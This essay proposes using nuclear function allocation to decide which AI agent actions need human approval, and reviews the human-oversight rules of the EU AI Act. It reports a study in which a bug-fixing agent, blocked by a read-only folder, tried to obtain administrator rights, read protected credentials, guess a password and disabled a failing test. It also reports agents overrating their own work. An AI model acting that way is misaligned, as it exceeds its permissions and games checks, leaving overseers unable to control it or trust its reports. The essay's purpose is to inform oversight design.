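# Using nuclear function allocation to decide which AI decisions need human approval

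## What function allocation is and what it could decide about AI

Function allocation is the documented process of deciding, with reasons, whether people, machines or both should perform each function of a system. It comes from human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them. Nuclear regulators expect companies to use function allocation when they design or modify a plant. A nuclear site may have thousands of functions. An automatic system normally stops the chain reaction after a sudden fault, because there is little time for thought. People normally work out what went wrong and whether the plant can safely restart.

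Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar sorting problem. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may be able to send messages, change software and pay bills, and somebody has to decide which of those actions need a person's approval. Lawmakers often respond with a general demand for human involvement, whereas a nuclear designer has to justify the assignments function by function. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a count of over forty US government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions, and complain that regulators often add the human carelessly.

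### Terms

A function is something a system must do to reach a goal, described without saying whether a person or a machine does it. "Remove heat from the reactor core after shutdown" is a function, but "the operator starts the cooling pump" is not, because it specifies who acts. A designer carries out function allocation for emergency shutdown and the later restart by giving the first to an automatic protection system, giving the second to the control room crew, and writing down why.

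In a human-in-the-loop system, the system cannot act until a person has decided or approved. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor said military drones worked this way at the time, with a person identifying the target and approving the launch. In a human-on-the-loop system, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, an air defence battery fires at incoming rockets while a crew watches and can stop it.

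An approval requirement is a rule that a specified kind of AI action may not take effect until a person agrees to it. For example, a company might require an accountant's agreement before its AI agent pays a new supplier. Legislators have begun to write similar rules. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of US legislation, describes a Washington State law that will require a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions.

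Writers use "in the loop" differently. Crootof and her co-authors apply it to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including people whom other writers would describe as "on the loop". They deliberately left effectiveness out of their definition because the law regularly puts people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do what the lawmaker wants. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. Similarly, an approval requirement specifies who must agree but does not ensure that this person would notice a bad action.

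### From a list to a procedure

*Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) traces function allocation to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. The list had one column for what people do better, such as improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, and another for what machines do better, such as responding quickly to control signals and performing repetitive work. The designer matched each function to a column. Critics have long thought this too simple, and some entries are out of date. For example, Fitts thought people were better at storing very large amounts of information for a long time.

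In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the state of the reactor and part of the core melted. The accident turned regulators' attention to the control room, and US rules came to require certain applicants for reactor construction permits to submit a control room design that reflected state-of-the-art human factors principles. The accident had less effect on function allocation. In *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (TECDOC-668, 1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that European studies after the accident had covered design, training, simulation and management but included little formal examination of the role that designers had assigned to operators.

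The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned and published *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control* (NUREG/CR-3331; Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983), which sets out steps for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should perform each control function. Pulliam and colleagues called allocation "an intractable problem" that became more severe as systems grew more complex. They did not expect their procedures to solve it, only to make sure that designers considered it in an orderly and rational way.

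Nine years later, IAEA experts from eight countries found that designers were still making these assignments ad hoc. An existing international standard called for a formal assignment of functions but didn't define how to make one. The experts supplied a method, but they ruled out a single deterministic solution and left some steps to judgment. They also predicted that as automation took over the more prescriptive tasks, the operator would become a "situation manager" who handled the unexpected.

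The International Electrotechnical Commission drew on the IAEA's work in its standard IEC 61839, published in Britain as BS EN 61839:2014. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) restructured its own guide, NS-TAST-GD-064, to match the process in that standard. The current version is Issue 5 of *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (May 2023). ONR wrote it for its inspectors, who judge nuclear companies' safety submissions. A company may use another process if it can show that the process is adequate. ONR treats the standard as good practice, with the reservation that it covers only nuclear safety and so gives no help when safety and security conflict.

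Despite all this guidance, Kovesdi and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory found few published real-world cases of function allocation in the United States, and most of the existing guidance assumes that designers start with a new plant. Their report tries to fill part of this gap by demonstrating the method on a first-of-a-kind digital upgrade of a plant's control systems. Endorsement by several regulators is good evidence that specialists regard function allocation as sound engineering, but much weaker evidence that it leads to better assignments than an experienced team would reach without it.

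### The four steps and what each produces

ONR divides function allocation into four steps: identify the functions, develop the allocation criteria, allocate the functions, and verify and validate the result.

Identifying the functions produces a hierarchy, with the overall goals at the top, system-level functions in the middle and detailed control and monitoring functions at the bottom. For an AI agent that handles supplier payments, the top might be "pay suppliers what the company owes them" and the bottom might include "change a supplier's bank details". How the analyst draws this hierarchy affects every later step. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car to a requested floor, no human is in the loop, since lift operators have gone, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is. A rule requiring "a human in the loop" for a lift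 would therefore be meaningless unless it specified the task.

This step produces a written set of criteria for deciding each assignment. ONR wants a team to finish the set before it allocates any functions, so that it cannot settle on an answer and then look for reasons. The criteria must cover legal requirements, conflicts between functions, and the effect of an automatic system on the person who works beside it, as well as what people and machines are each good at. For the payment agent, the criteria might include how large a loss an error could cause, whether the company could recover the money, and whether an accountant would have the information to spot the error.

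Allocation produces a record of who or what performs each function, why, and which criteria contributed to the decision. An approval requirement would first appear in this record, as one of several possible entries. For "change a supplier's bank details", the entry might be that the agent prepares the change and an accountant must approve it, because a fraudulent change could send every later payment to a thief. Someone who disagreed could challenge that reason, which is hard to do with a policy that contains only a promise of human oversight.

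Verification and validation produce the evidence. Verification checks that the design meets the relevant standards and gives people the instruments, alarms, procedures and training that their tasks need. Validation tests performance against defined targets, and for a new reactor control room it must include trials of the technology, people, training and procedures together. ONR asks for more evidence when a function matters more to risk or is more complex to deliver, and it expects companies to keep monitoring afterwards because some problems appear only in real use. The accountant's approval would need the same testing, because the entry in the record is an assumption until somebody has tested whether accountants catch fraudulent changes that the agent has prepared.

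### The question for AI

Can these four steps produce a defensible list of AI decisions that need a person's approval? A list is defensible here if a critic could find the function, criteria, reason and evidence for each decision on the list and each one left off. Two competent teams might still produce different lists. The IAEA's experts accepted this for reactors when they gave up on a deterministic solution.

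Function allocation cannot determine whether human oversight of AI is desirable in general. People want humans involved in decisions for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play. Some correct errors, while others protect the dignity of the person affected, provide someone to hold accountable, or preserve a job. They take no collective position on which decisions society should delegate to machines, but they point out that an incoming missile has no claim, on grounds of dignity, to a human decision, whereas a defendant awaiting sentence might have one even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than the judge did. A nuclear safety engineer has no criterion for judging such a claim. If a legislature decides that only a judge may pass sentence, the designer must meet that legal requirement, which is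 set outside function allocation.

The governing principle of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is that designers should minimise how much a plant depends on human action to stay safe or return to safety, so the nuclear method does not start with a preference for human approval. Designers must substantiate any dependence that remains, which means producing evidence that the person or machine will deliver the function as claimed. ONR also expects automatic systems to handle fast faults, typically those that develop in under 30 minutes, without human help. Under this approach, an approval requirement would be a claim on human action, a statement in a safety argument that a person will reliably do something, and whoever made the claim would have to prove it.

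Human inaction has different consequences in the two settings, which complicates the comparison. A reactor fault continues if the operator does nothing, whereas a payment requested by an AI agent is not made unless the accountant approves it. A slow or absent approver is therefore often harmless, unlike a slow operator, and the greater danger is an approver who agrees too easily. But when the AI's action is itself a response to an emergency, delay does damage too. An AI version of function allocation would have to establish, for each function, whether delay is harmful.

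### Who has proposed the transfer

The idea of using function allocation to decide where a human belongs in an AI system is about a decade old, and it appeared early in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation* (Canellas and Haga, 2015) proposed it for those weapons. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) derived a rule from the same literature that regulators should weigh responsibility for an outcome against the authority to perform the function. For example, an airline crew remain responsible for the flight while the autopilot exercises much of the authority. A robotics professor in Technology and Society likewise called the argument over meaningful human control of weapons a discussion about role allocation. She argued that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide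 in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions, so allocation need not favour approval at the moment of firing. She also argued that autonomous weapons should pass strict certification.

*Framing Human-Automation Regulation* (Canellas, Miller and colleagues, 2020), first written for a 2017 law conference, made a broader proposal. It offered cognitive engineering, the study of how people think and decide when they work with complex technology, as a foundation for regulating all kinds of human-automation systems. One of its six authors was from Canadian Nuclear Laboratories.

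The closest proposal to applying nuclear practice to AI in general is an article by Crootof and colleagues. They present US regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models for governing AI systems that include a human, and they urge lawmakers to state what the human is there to do and then regulate the whole system to that end. From the nuclear case, they take the NRC's approach to control room design, including 563 pages of guidelines on displays, alarms and workstations, but not the procedure for dividing tasks between people and machines. They caution that all three models come from fields where failures often injure or kill people, and that such costly regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also draws lessons for AI from Three Mile Island and other disasters, but it focuses on how to analyze risk across whole systems.

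Researchers who design human-AI work have drawn on the same human factors ideas as the nuclear industry, but independently of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) builds on a division of automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, the same four stages that ONR gives its inspectors. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) applies allocation to mixed groups of people and software agents, in which the lead can pass back and forth. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) offers an allocation method designed mainly to leave people with psychologically meaningful work.

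Two of these frameworks come close to producing approval requirements. *HAIF* (2026) rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can check the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on that type of task before. A table then converts the ratings into an autonomy tier. A well-defined, easily checked task on which the AI has a mature record gets the fourth and highest tier if errors would be minor, but only the second if they would be serious. An AI that has never performed a type of task starts as "unproven", whatever its general abilities, and can advance only on evidence from lower tiers. This method resembles ONR's criteria and allocation steps, and it requires evidence before autonomy increases.

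*Human Tool* (2026) describes an AI system that breaks a task into subtasks and calls on a person when one of them needs human capability, private information or explicit authorisation. The system makes this allocation itself as it works, whereas in a nuclear plant a team of people makes it beforehand and keeps a record that an inspector can examine. The difference is serious for approval requirements because an agent that misjudges the danger of an action may also misjudge whether to ask for approval.

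No regulator appears to have applied nuclear function allocation to AI at large. Nuclear regulators have written about AI inside plants, and bodies such as the European Data Protection Supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), have discussed oversight in general terms. Anyone who wants to apply the method more widely has to work out, step by step, how to adapt it from the nuclear documents. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can assume that a company already has a safety analysis listing the plant's faults, a team with specialists from control engineering to cyber security, and an inspector who will ask for its reasons. A business that deploys an AI agent may have none of these.

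## Listing what an AI system does, including tasks nobody foresaw

### Breaking goals into functions

Function allocation depends on a complete list of functions, since nobody can assign a function that isn't on the list. For a new plant, ONR expects a company to divide its goals into sub-goals, and those into functions small enough to assign. In a reactor, "keep the fuel from overheating" might include "remove heat after shutdown", which might include "keep the water in the steam generator at the right level".

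ONR offers two rules for when an analyst can stop breaking down a function. The first applies when the function no longer involves any control, as with a tank that only has to hold water. The second applies when the function controls a single parameter, such as one water level, or a single actuator, the device that moves a valve or a rod.

Pulliam and colleagues, who wrote the 1983 method for the US regulator, define a function by what it produces, which may be physical, such as steam, or information, such as an up-to-date report for electricity grid operators. They accept that analysts can divide most systems into functions in more than one way, and consider no division wrong if the resulting system does its job. They also distinguish functions a plant needs to produce anything from functions that make it more reliable. To tell them apart, the analyst imagines removing a unit and asks whether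 the plant could still produce its output. A plant can generate electricity without its emergency power supply, so an analyst who worked backwards from electricity alone could leave that supply off the list.

ONR also expects each function to fit one of its four stages. For a leaking pipe, information acquisition would be reading the water level, information analysis would be working out that the pipe is leaking, decision and action selection would be choosing to start a reserve pump, and action implementation would be starting it. A machine can do some of these stages and a person can do the rest.

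The list has to cover much more than normal operation. ONR includes start-up, shutdown, maintenance, testing, and every fault in the design basis, which is the set of faults and conditions that a company designs a plant to withstand and shows it can withstand. It also includes accidents beyond the design basis, security, and safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material. Functions from different categories can conflict. In ONR's example, an automatic access system protects a vital area, but operators might have to enter that area quickly during a fault. An analyst who studied security and safety separately would probably miss the conflict. Because the list is so long, ONR tells inspectors to concentrate on the functions that carry the most risk, occur often, or make the heaviest demands on the technology or the operator.

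### An agent that maintains a payment company's servers

Suppose a payment company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. The overall goal is that customers' payments go through correctly and nobody steals money or data. The table lists eight functions that serve this goal. Logs are records of the servers' activity, and a firewall controls which network traffic can reach the servers.

| Function | Stage | Human work if the agent performs it |
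|---|---|---|
| Read server logs | Information acquisition | Check that the logs are complete and hide customers' card numbers |
| Detect an intrusion | Information analysis | Investigate alarms and stage mock attacks to test detection |
| Diagnose a fault | Information analysis | Keep enough knowledge of the servers to question a diagnosis |
| Choose a repair | Decision and action selection | Update the repair policy when the business changes |
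| Restart a service | Action implementation | Take over if the service does not come back, and look for duplicate payments |
| Change a firewall rule | Action implementation | Review old rules and remove temporary exceptions |
| Release new code | Action implementation | Maintain the tests and a way back to the previous version |
| Delete old data | Action implementation | Keep the retention rules current and test the backups |

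The company should split some of these entries further, until each part fits one stage. Before a firewall rule is changed, for example, a person or a system must notice the traffic, judge that it is hostile and decide to block it. Without this split, assigning "delete old data" to the agent would also let it decide which data are old.

The company's list should also be as broad as a nuclear one, covering routine maintenance, foreseeable faults such as a failed disk, attacks, and events worse than any the company designed for, such as losing a data centre and its backup on the same day. Some tasks will conflict here too. For example, the agent might respond to an attack by blocking all outside connections, including the one engineers need to restore the service.

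The last column of the table matters because automation rarely removes all the human work from a function. ONR warns that testing, maintaining and recovering an automatic system may be harder than the work it took over, and it expects companies to record these supporting tasks. For example, an engineer can restart a service with one command, but might need a day to find out why an agent restarted it forty times overnight.

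### What novelty does to the list

ONR's rule about stopping at a single actuator gives little help with an AI agent that has a command line, where it types instructions to the computer. A reactor's protection system can do only what its hardware allows, but the agent's actuator is the command line, which it can use to do anything its account permits, from reading a log to erasing a database. However far the analyst divides the work, they won't reach a finite set of things to control.

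*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, that had to fix a bug in a software library. The researchers had made the source folder read-only. Within five steps, the agent had seen enough to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could restore access. It still tried to obtain administrator rights, tried to read protected credentials and disabled the failing test. Few analysts would have listed obtaining administrator rights as a function of a bug-fixing agent.

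A model's developer has even less chance of listing everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, the actions that agents take through other software. The calls included retrieving patient records, trading cryptocurrency and moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories, although Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated. EU law relies on a declared "intended purpose", which describes what an agent is for but does not restrict what its account can do.

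An unlisted task also has no record of how often the agent succeeds at it, so the designer has to guess from similar tasks. Nuclear designers do this too. Pulliam and colleagues say that expert judgment rests almost entirely on experience with comparable technology, and that a completely new technology has an enormous number of unknowns.

An AI agent that can do one task may fail at a similar one. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes an agent that researchers trained in a simulated household by rewarding success on four types of task, including heating an object. They then tested it on two types left out of training. It succeeded 58.1% of the time at cooling an object and 36.0% of the time on the other type, although most people who can heat a cup of water can also cool one. A training method intended to encourage exploration improved both results. Results from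 a small simulated household are weak evidence about the best current models, and there is some contrary evidence. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that leading agents can adapt to languages they have rarely seen by writing programs that produce other programs. However, those languages were public, so the training data may have included examples, and the researchers did not test tasks outside programming. An agent may well succeed at a new task, but the designer has no evidence on which to base the assignment.

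Finally, a new model can make an old allocation out of date. ONR expects companies to re-examine an allocation inherited from an earlier design for a new plant, rather than assume it is still valid, and to revisit historical allocations during the periodic safety reviews of an old plant. Operating experience can support only part of the case. If the payment company puts a new model into its agent, "diagnose a fault" stays on the list under the same name, but the evidence about how well the agent does it comes from the old model. The new model may also attempt tasks that the old one couldn't do.

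AI models change much faster than reactors. ONR has scheduled the next major review of its 2023 guide for May 2028. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a model to complete it in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4.

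If the company reviewed its allocations as rarely as a nuclear operator does, it would be relying on evidence about models it had replaced long ago. It cannot use general scores to decide which assignments to change, because a model may improve on average and still get worse at, say, recognising when a backup is incomplete. The company would do better to treat each change of model like a modification to a nuclear plant and repeat its tests, beginning with the functions where a mistake would do the most harm. Some approval requirements might turn out to be unnecessary. Pulliam and colleagues recommend recording the options that designers rejected as well as those they chose, which would spare the company from starting again each time.

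### Rules about effects and a permitted range

Since nobody can list every task, the company could classify actions by their effects. It would ask whether it could undo an action, how many servers or customers the action would reach, and what data, money or credentials it would expose. Bainbridge (1983) made a similar recommendation in *Ironies of Automation* for computers that check human operators for errors. She argued that unless the operator has to follow a specific sequence, the computer should check the effects of actions, because this makes no assumption about the operator's strategy. An agent may also reach a result in an unexpected way, but a rule that an engineer must approve any permanent erasure of customer records applies whether the agent is freeing disk space or fixing a bug.

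Such a rule might interrupt the agent less often than one would expect. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these judgments, and it looked at each action in isolation. An agent could create an account, give it access to a database and open the firewall to an outside address. An engineer could reverse each step in a minute, but couldn't retrieve customer data that had already left the company.

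Effects also depend on circumstances. Restarting a service might be harmless at three in the morning but leave payments half recorded during the daily settlement with banks. ONR makes the same point about reactors, where an allocation that suits one state of the plant may be wrong in another. The company's rules would therefore have to account for the time, the state of the servers and what the agent has already done.

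A permitted range deals with unforeseen tasks more directly. It lists what an AI system may do without asking, and within what limits. Everything else needs approval, including any task nobody thought of, so the company no longer has to foresee every dangerous task. For example, the agent might be allowed to read logs with the card numbers hidden, and to restart web servers one at a time, up to three times an hour, except during settlement. It might also be allowed to release code to one server in fifty if the code has passed every test. Firewall changes and deletions would need an engineer's approval.

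This works only if software outside the agent enforces the limits. A written instruction to stay within them would depend on the agent's own judgment. A general command line could also undermine them, because a permitted script might contain a forbidden command. The company could instead supply narrow tools, such as one that can only restart a named service. Each tool would then resemble a single actuator in a plant, so ONR's stopping rule could be used again.

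Companies that buy their models can do little more than this. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants* (Kovesdi, 2022) describes a similar constraint at older plants, which buy commercial control systems they can configure in only a few ways. The payment company probably can't redesign its model either, but it can decide which accounts and tools the agent gets.

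A permitted range makes the agent less flexible. A company that bought a general-purpose agent to deal with unusual faults will find that these often fall outside the range. If the range is too narrow, engineers will get so many requests that they may stop reading them carefully, but if it is too wide, the agent can combine permitted actions in ways that nobody considered. The company could record every request for an action outside the range and test the common actions before deciding whether to permit them.

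### Whether models know when to stop and ask

Early evidence was discouraging about whether an agent could recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help, which would save the company from having to anticipate them. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reported that models trained to reason at length failed on unanswerable questions, where they should have admitted ignorance or pointed out the flaw in the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models could to some extent recognise internally whether a problem was solvable, but their answers often did not reflect this.

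Agents face a harder version of the problem because gaps may appear only after they have started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured several necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task referred to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question another language model, which played a colleague and answered only questions that addressed a real gap. With all the information supplied, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When the models had to work out what to ask, the highest success rate was below 40% on the database tasks and about 10% on the programming tasks.

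Trinh and colleagues scored the agents' questions as well as their answers. Precision, P, is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall, R, is the share of gaps that it resolves by asking. The combined score is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. An agent that resolved 80% of the gaps by asking fifty questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. The models averaged about 40% on database tasks and 37% on programming. In a further test on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but only 11% with just the written description. If a company asked its agent to list every uncertainty before starting a repair, the agent would therefore miss many of them.

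An agent may keep working even when it has enough evidence that it needs outside help. Chen and colleagues introduced faults into 102 software repair tasks and marked the step at which the agent's own results contained enough of this evidence. The agent reached this step in 98.6% of the runs that needed help, but in about a third it continued until it reached its limit of 80 steps. Every undesired request the researchers detected, such as guessing an administrator's password, came after the evidence was sufficient. A rule-based program identified the critical step, so the 98.6% measures the evidence available to the models, not what they understood. The faults mostly produced plain error messages, and an agent would probably find it harder to recognise an unfamiliar situation in which all its commands appeared to work.

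Agents' own estimates of success are also unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks and asked them to review the finished work. On average the models gave the work a 61% to 77% chance of being correct, but the true success rates were 22% to 35%. The researchers also asked for estimates during the work. Confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failures. If the payment company told its agent to stop whenever its confidence dropped, the agent would be about as likely to interrupt a good repair as a bad one.

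Some results are more encouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it cautioned that the questions may not have come at the right moments. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for handing a problem to a person, which cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, so the researchers added a separate monitor that prompted a review when it detected signs that the model was blocked. The share of tasks the model solved after the researchers removed the fault rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

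Another approach is to have a separate model, rather than the agent, estimate confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a simple model that estimates an agent's chance of success from the record of its whole run, and reports better results than existing methods on eight benchmarks. Because the model uses the whole run, it is better suited to checking a finished repair than to stopping a dangerous command during the run.

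Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and may ask for help more reliably, but the payment company would need to test the model it uses. Until tests show that this model asks reliably, the company should rely on the permitted range to block dangerous actions and treat the agent's questions as extra protection within that range.

### People and unfamiliar problems

All these remedies send the strangest cases to a person, but people are often bad at unfamiliar problems too. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, described how automation makes this worse. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer doesn't know how to automate. Kovesdi lists this "leftover problem" among the standard criticisms of function allocation.

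Bainbridge argued that operators gradually lose the knowledge needed for these remaining tasks, because people retain and develop such knowledge by using it. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. She noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over suddenly must act on very little information. Training helps only up to a point, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and written procedures cannot cover every possibility. At the payment company, an engineer who used to fix several faults a day might now see only the few that the agent cannot fix. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the argument to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to reduce.

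Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft, but an engineer who approves a firewall change does not need an operator's manual skill. The loss of knowledge is still a serious objection, though having enough time partly answers it. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and an engineer can spend an hour investigating a proposed firewall change if the servers are running normally.

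For emergencies, Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown when shutting down is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response when a failure develops within seconds. If no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. The payment company can suspend its agent cheaply, but suspending payments would be expensive, so for some faults the company needs an automatic way to keep the service stable while engineers investigate.

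The company can also keep its engineers in practice. Bainbridge suggested regular hands-on control, and simulations of rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. The aim is to teach general problem-solving strategies, since nobody can rehearse the right response to an unknown fault. This is expensive, and she suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Engineers also need a good account of what the agent has already done. Chen and colleagues found that agents almost always named the obstacle when they requested help, but in 35.7% of requests they only partly described their progress and what they had tested.

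For some functions, neither the agent nor the engineer will be good enough. ONR warns inspectors not to assume that an operator can do a job just because the technology cannot. Pulliam and colleagues rate people and machines separately on each function, and where both are unacceptable, they advise designers to redesign the function or include it only as a last resort. The payment company might find that neither its agent nor a busy engineer can reliably tell which old records the law requires it to keep. It could then change "delete old data" so that the records first move to a locked archive for ninety days, giving it time to find and reverse mistakes.

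## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Nuclear designers first settle any assignments of tasks to people or machines that the law fixes, then weigh the others, so a company applying their method to AI in Europe would have to start with the EU AI Act. For most high-risk systems, the Act requires that people can monitor, override and stop the system, but it does not require them to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

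The oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Other systems are high-risk because they are products or safety components covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

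### Article 14

The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The article sets no threshold for "effectively". Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

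The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the article contains no scale for judging what is commensurate. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that shows which facts lowered an applicant's credit score. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of large loans. The provider must identify both kinds of measure before the system goes on the market.

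The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
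- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A loan officer could have all five abilities and never see most applications. If a bank let its system grant small loans automatically, Article 14 would require that the officer be able to reverse a decision and stop the system, but it would not require the officer to approve each loan. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that it cannot override. These constraints resemble a permitted range enforced by software outside the agent. However, a recital only helps to interpret the law and does not itself create a duty.

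The fifth paragraph requires human approval for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned supporters, the guards could not remove the visitor on that basis until two such people had confirmed the match. Recital 73 allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests that an automatic log of both checks could be enough. Such a log would not show whether the first person's check had influenced the second's.

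This rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force might therefore not need a second checker.

### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A bank, for example, would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to tell applicants that it uses the system, and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. If it had reason to think the system presented a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

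Article 26 also requires human involvement in some police work. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. The initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence is exempt. The authorisation covers a use of the system rather than each match, and police do not always need it before they use the system. They also may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

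Apart from such special cases, the deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the law firm newsletter *In Principle*, describes the Act as unclear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not set a level of performance. A bank could appoint an experienced officer with full authority to overrule the system, then give that officer 300 applications a day. One could argue that the officer lacked the "necessary support", but Article 26 contains no number that would settle the matter. *How to Test for Compliance* makes the related point that a checklist based on Article 14 could be easy to satisfy and still do too little to reduce risk.

 

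A longer checklist would not solve this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that one could add requirements indefinitely, such as particular skills for the overseer or a maximum session length.

### In the loop or on the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by their causal effect. It calls a person in the loop constitutive because no decision takes effect until that person acts, and a person on the loop corrective because that person can redirect a process already running.

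A bank officer is in the loop if the system sends a refusal only after the officer clicks "agree". The officer is on the loop if the system sends the refusal after ten minutes unless the officer objects. The two screens might look almost the same, but only the second system will send refusals while the officer is at lunch.

Baum and Laux also divide corrective roles by timing. A person can intervene before a decision takes effect, review past decisions to improve future ones, or set limits in advance. They think limits set in advance may remain workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to watch. A permitted range is one such limit, but it would probably not satisfy Article 14 by itself, because overseers must also be able to monitor the system and stop it.

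Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 describes a person on the loop, because someone who monitors and intervenes is outside a process that otherwise runs without them. They contrast it with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The natural reading of Article 22 is that a person must be in the loop, but someone who approves everything satisfies that wording, at least on its face, without protecting anyone. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may give stronger protection.

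This account fits the first four paragraphs of Article 14 but not the fifth. The Act treats two-person verification as a form of human oversight, yet the verification is a gate, because the deployer cannot act on a match until two people have confirmed it. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles. Still, their claim that oversight always implies a corrective role does not fit how the Act uses the word.

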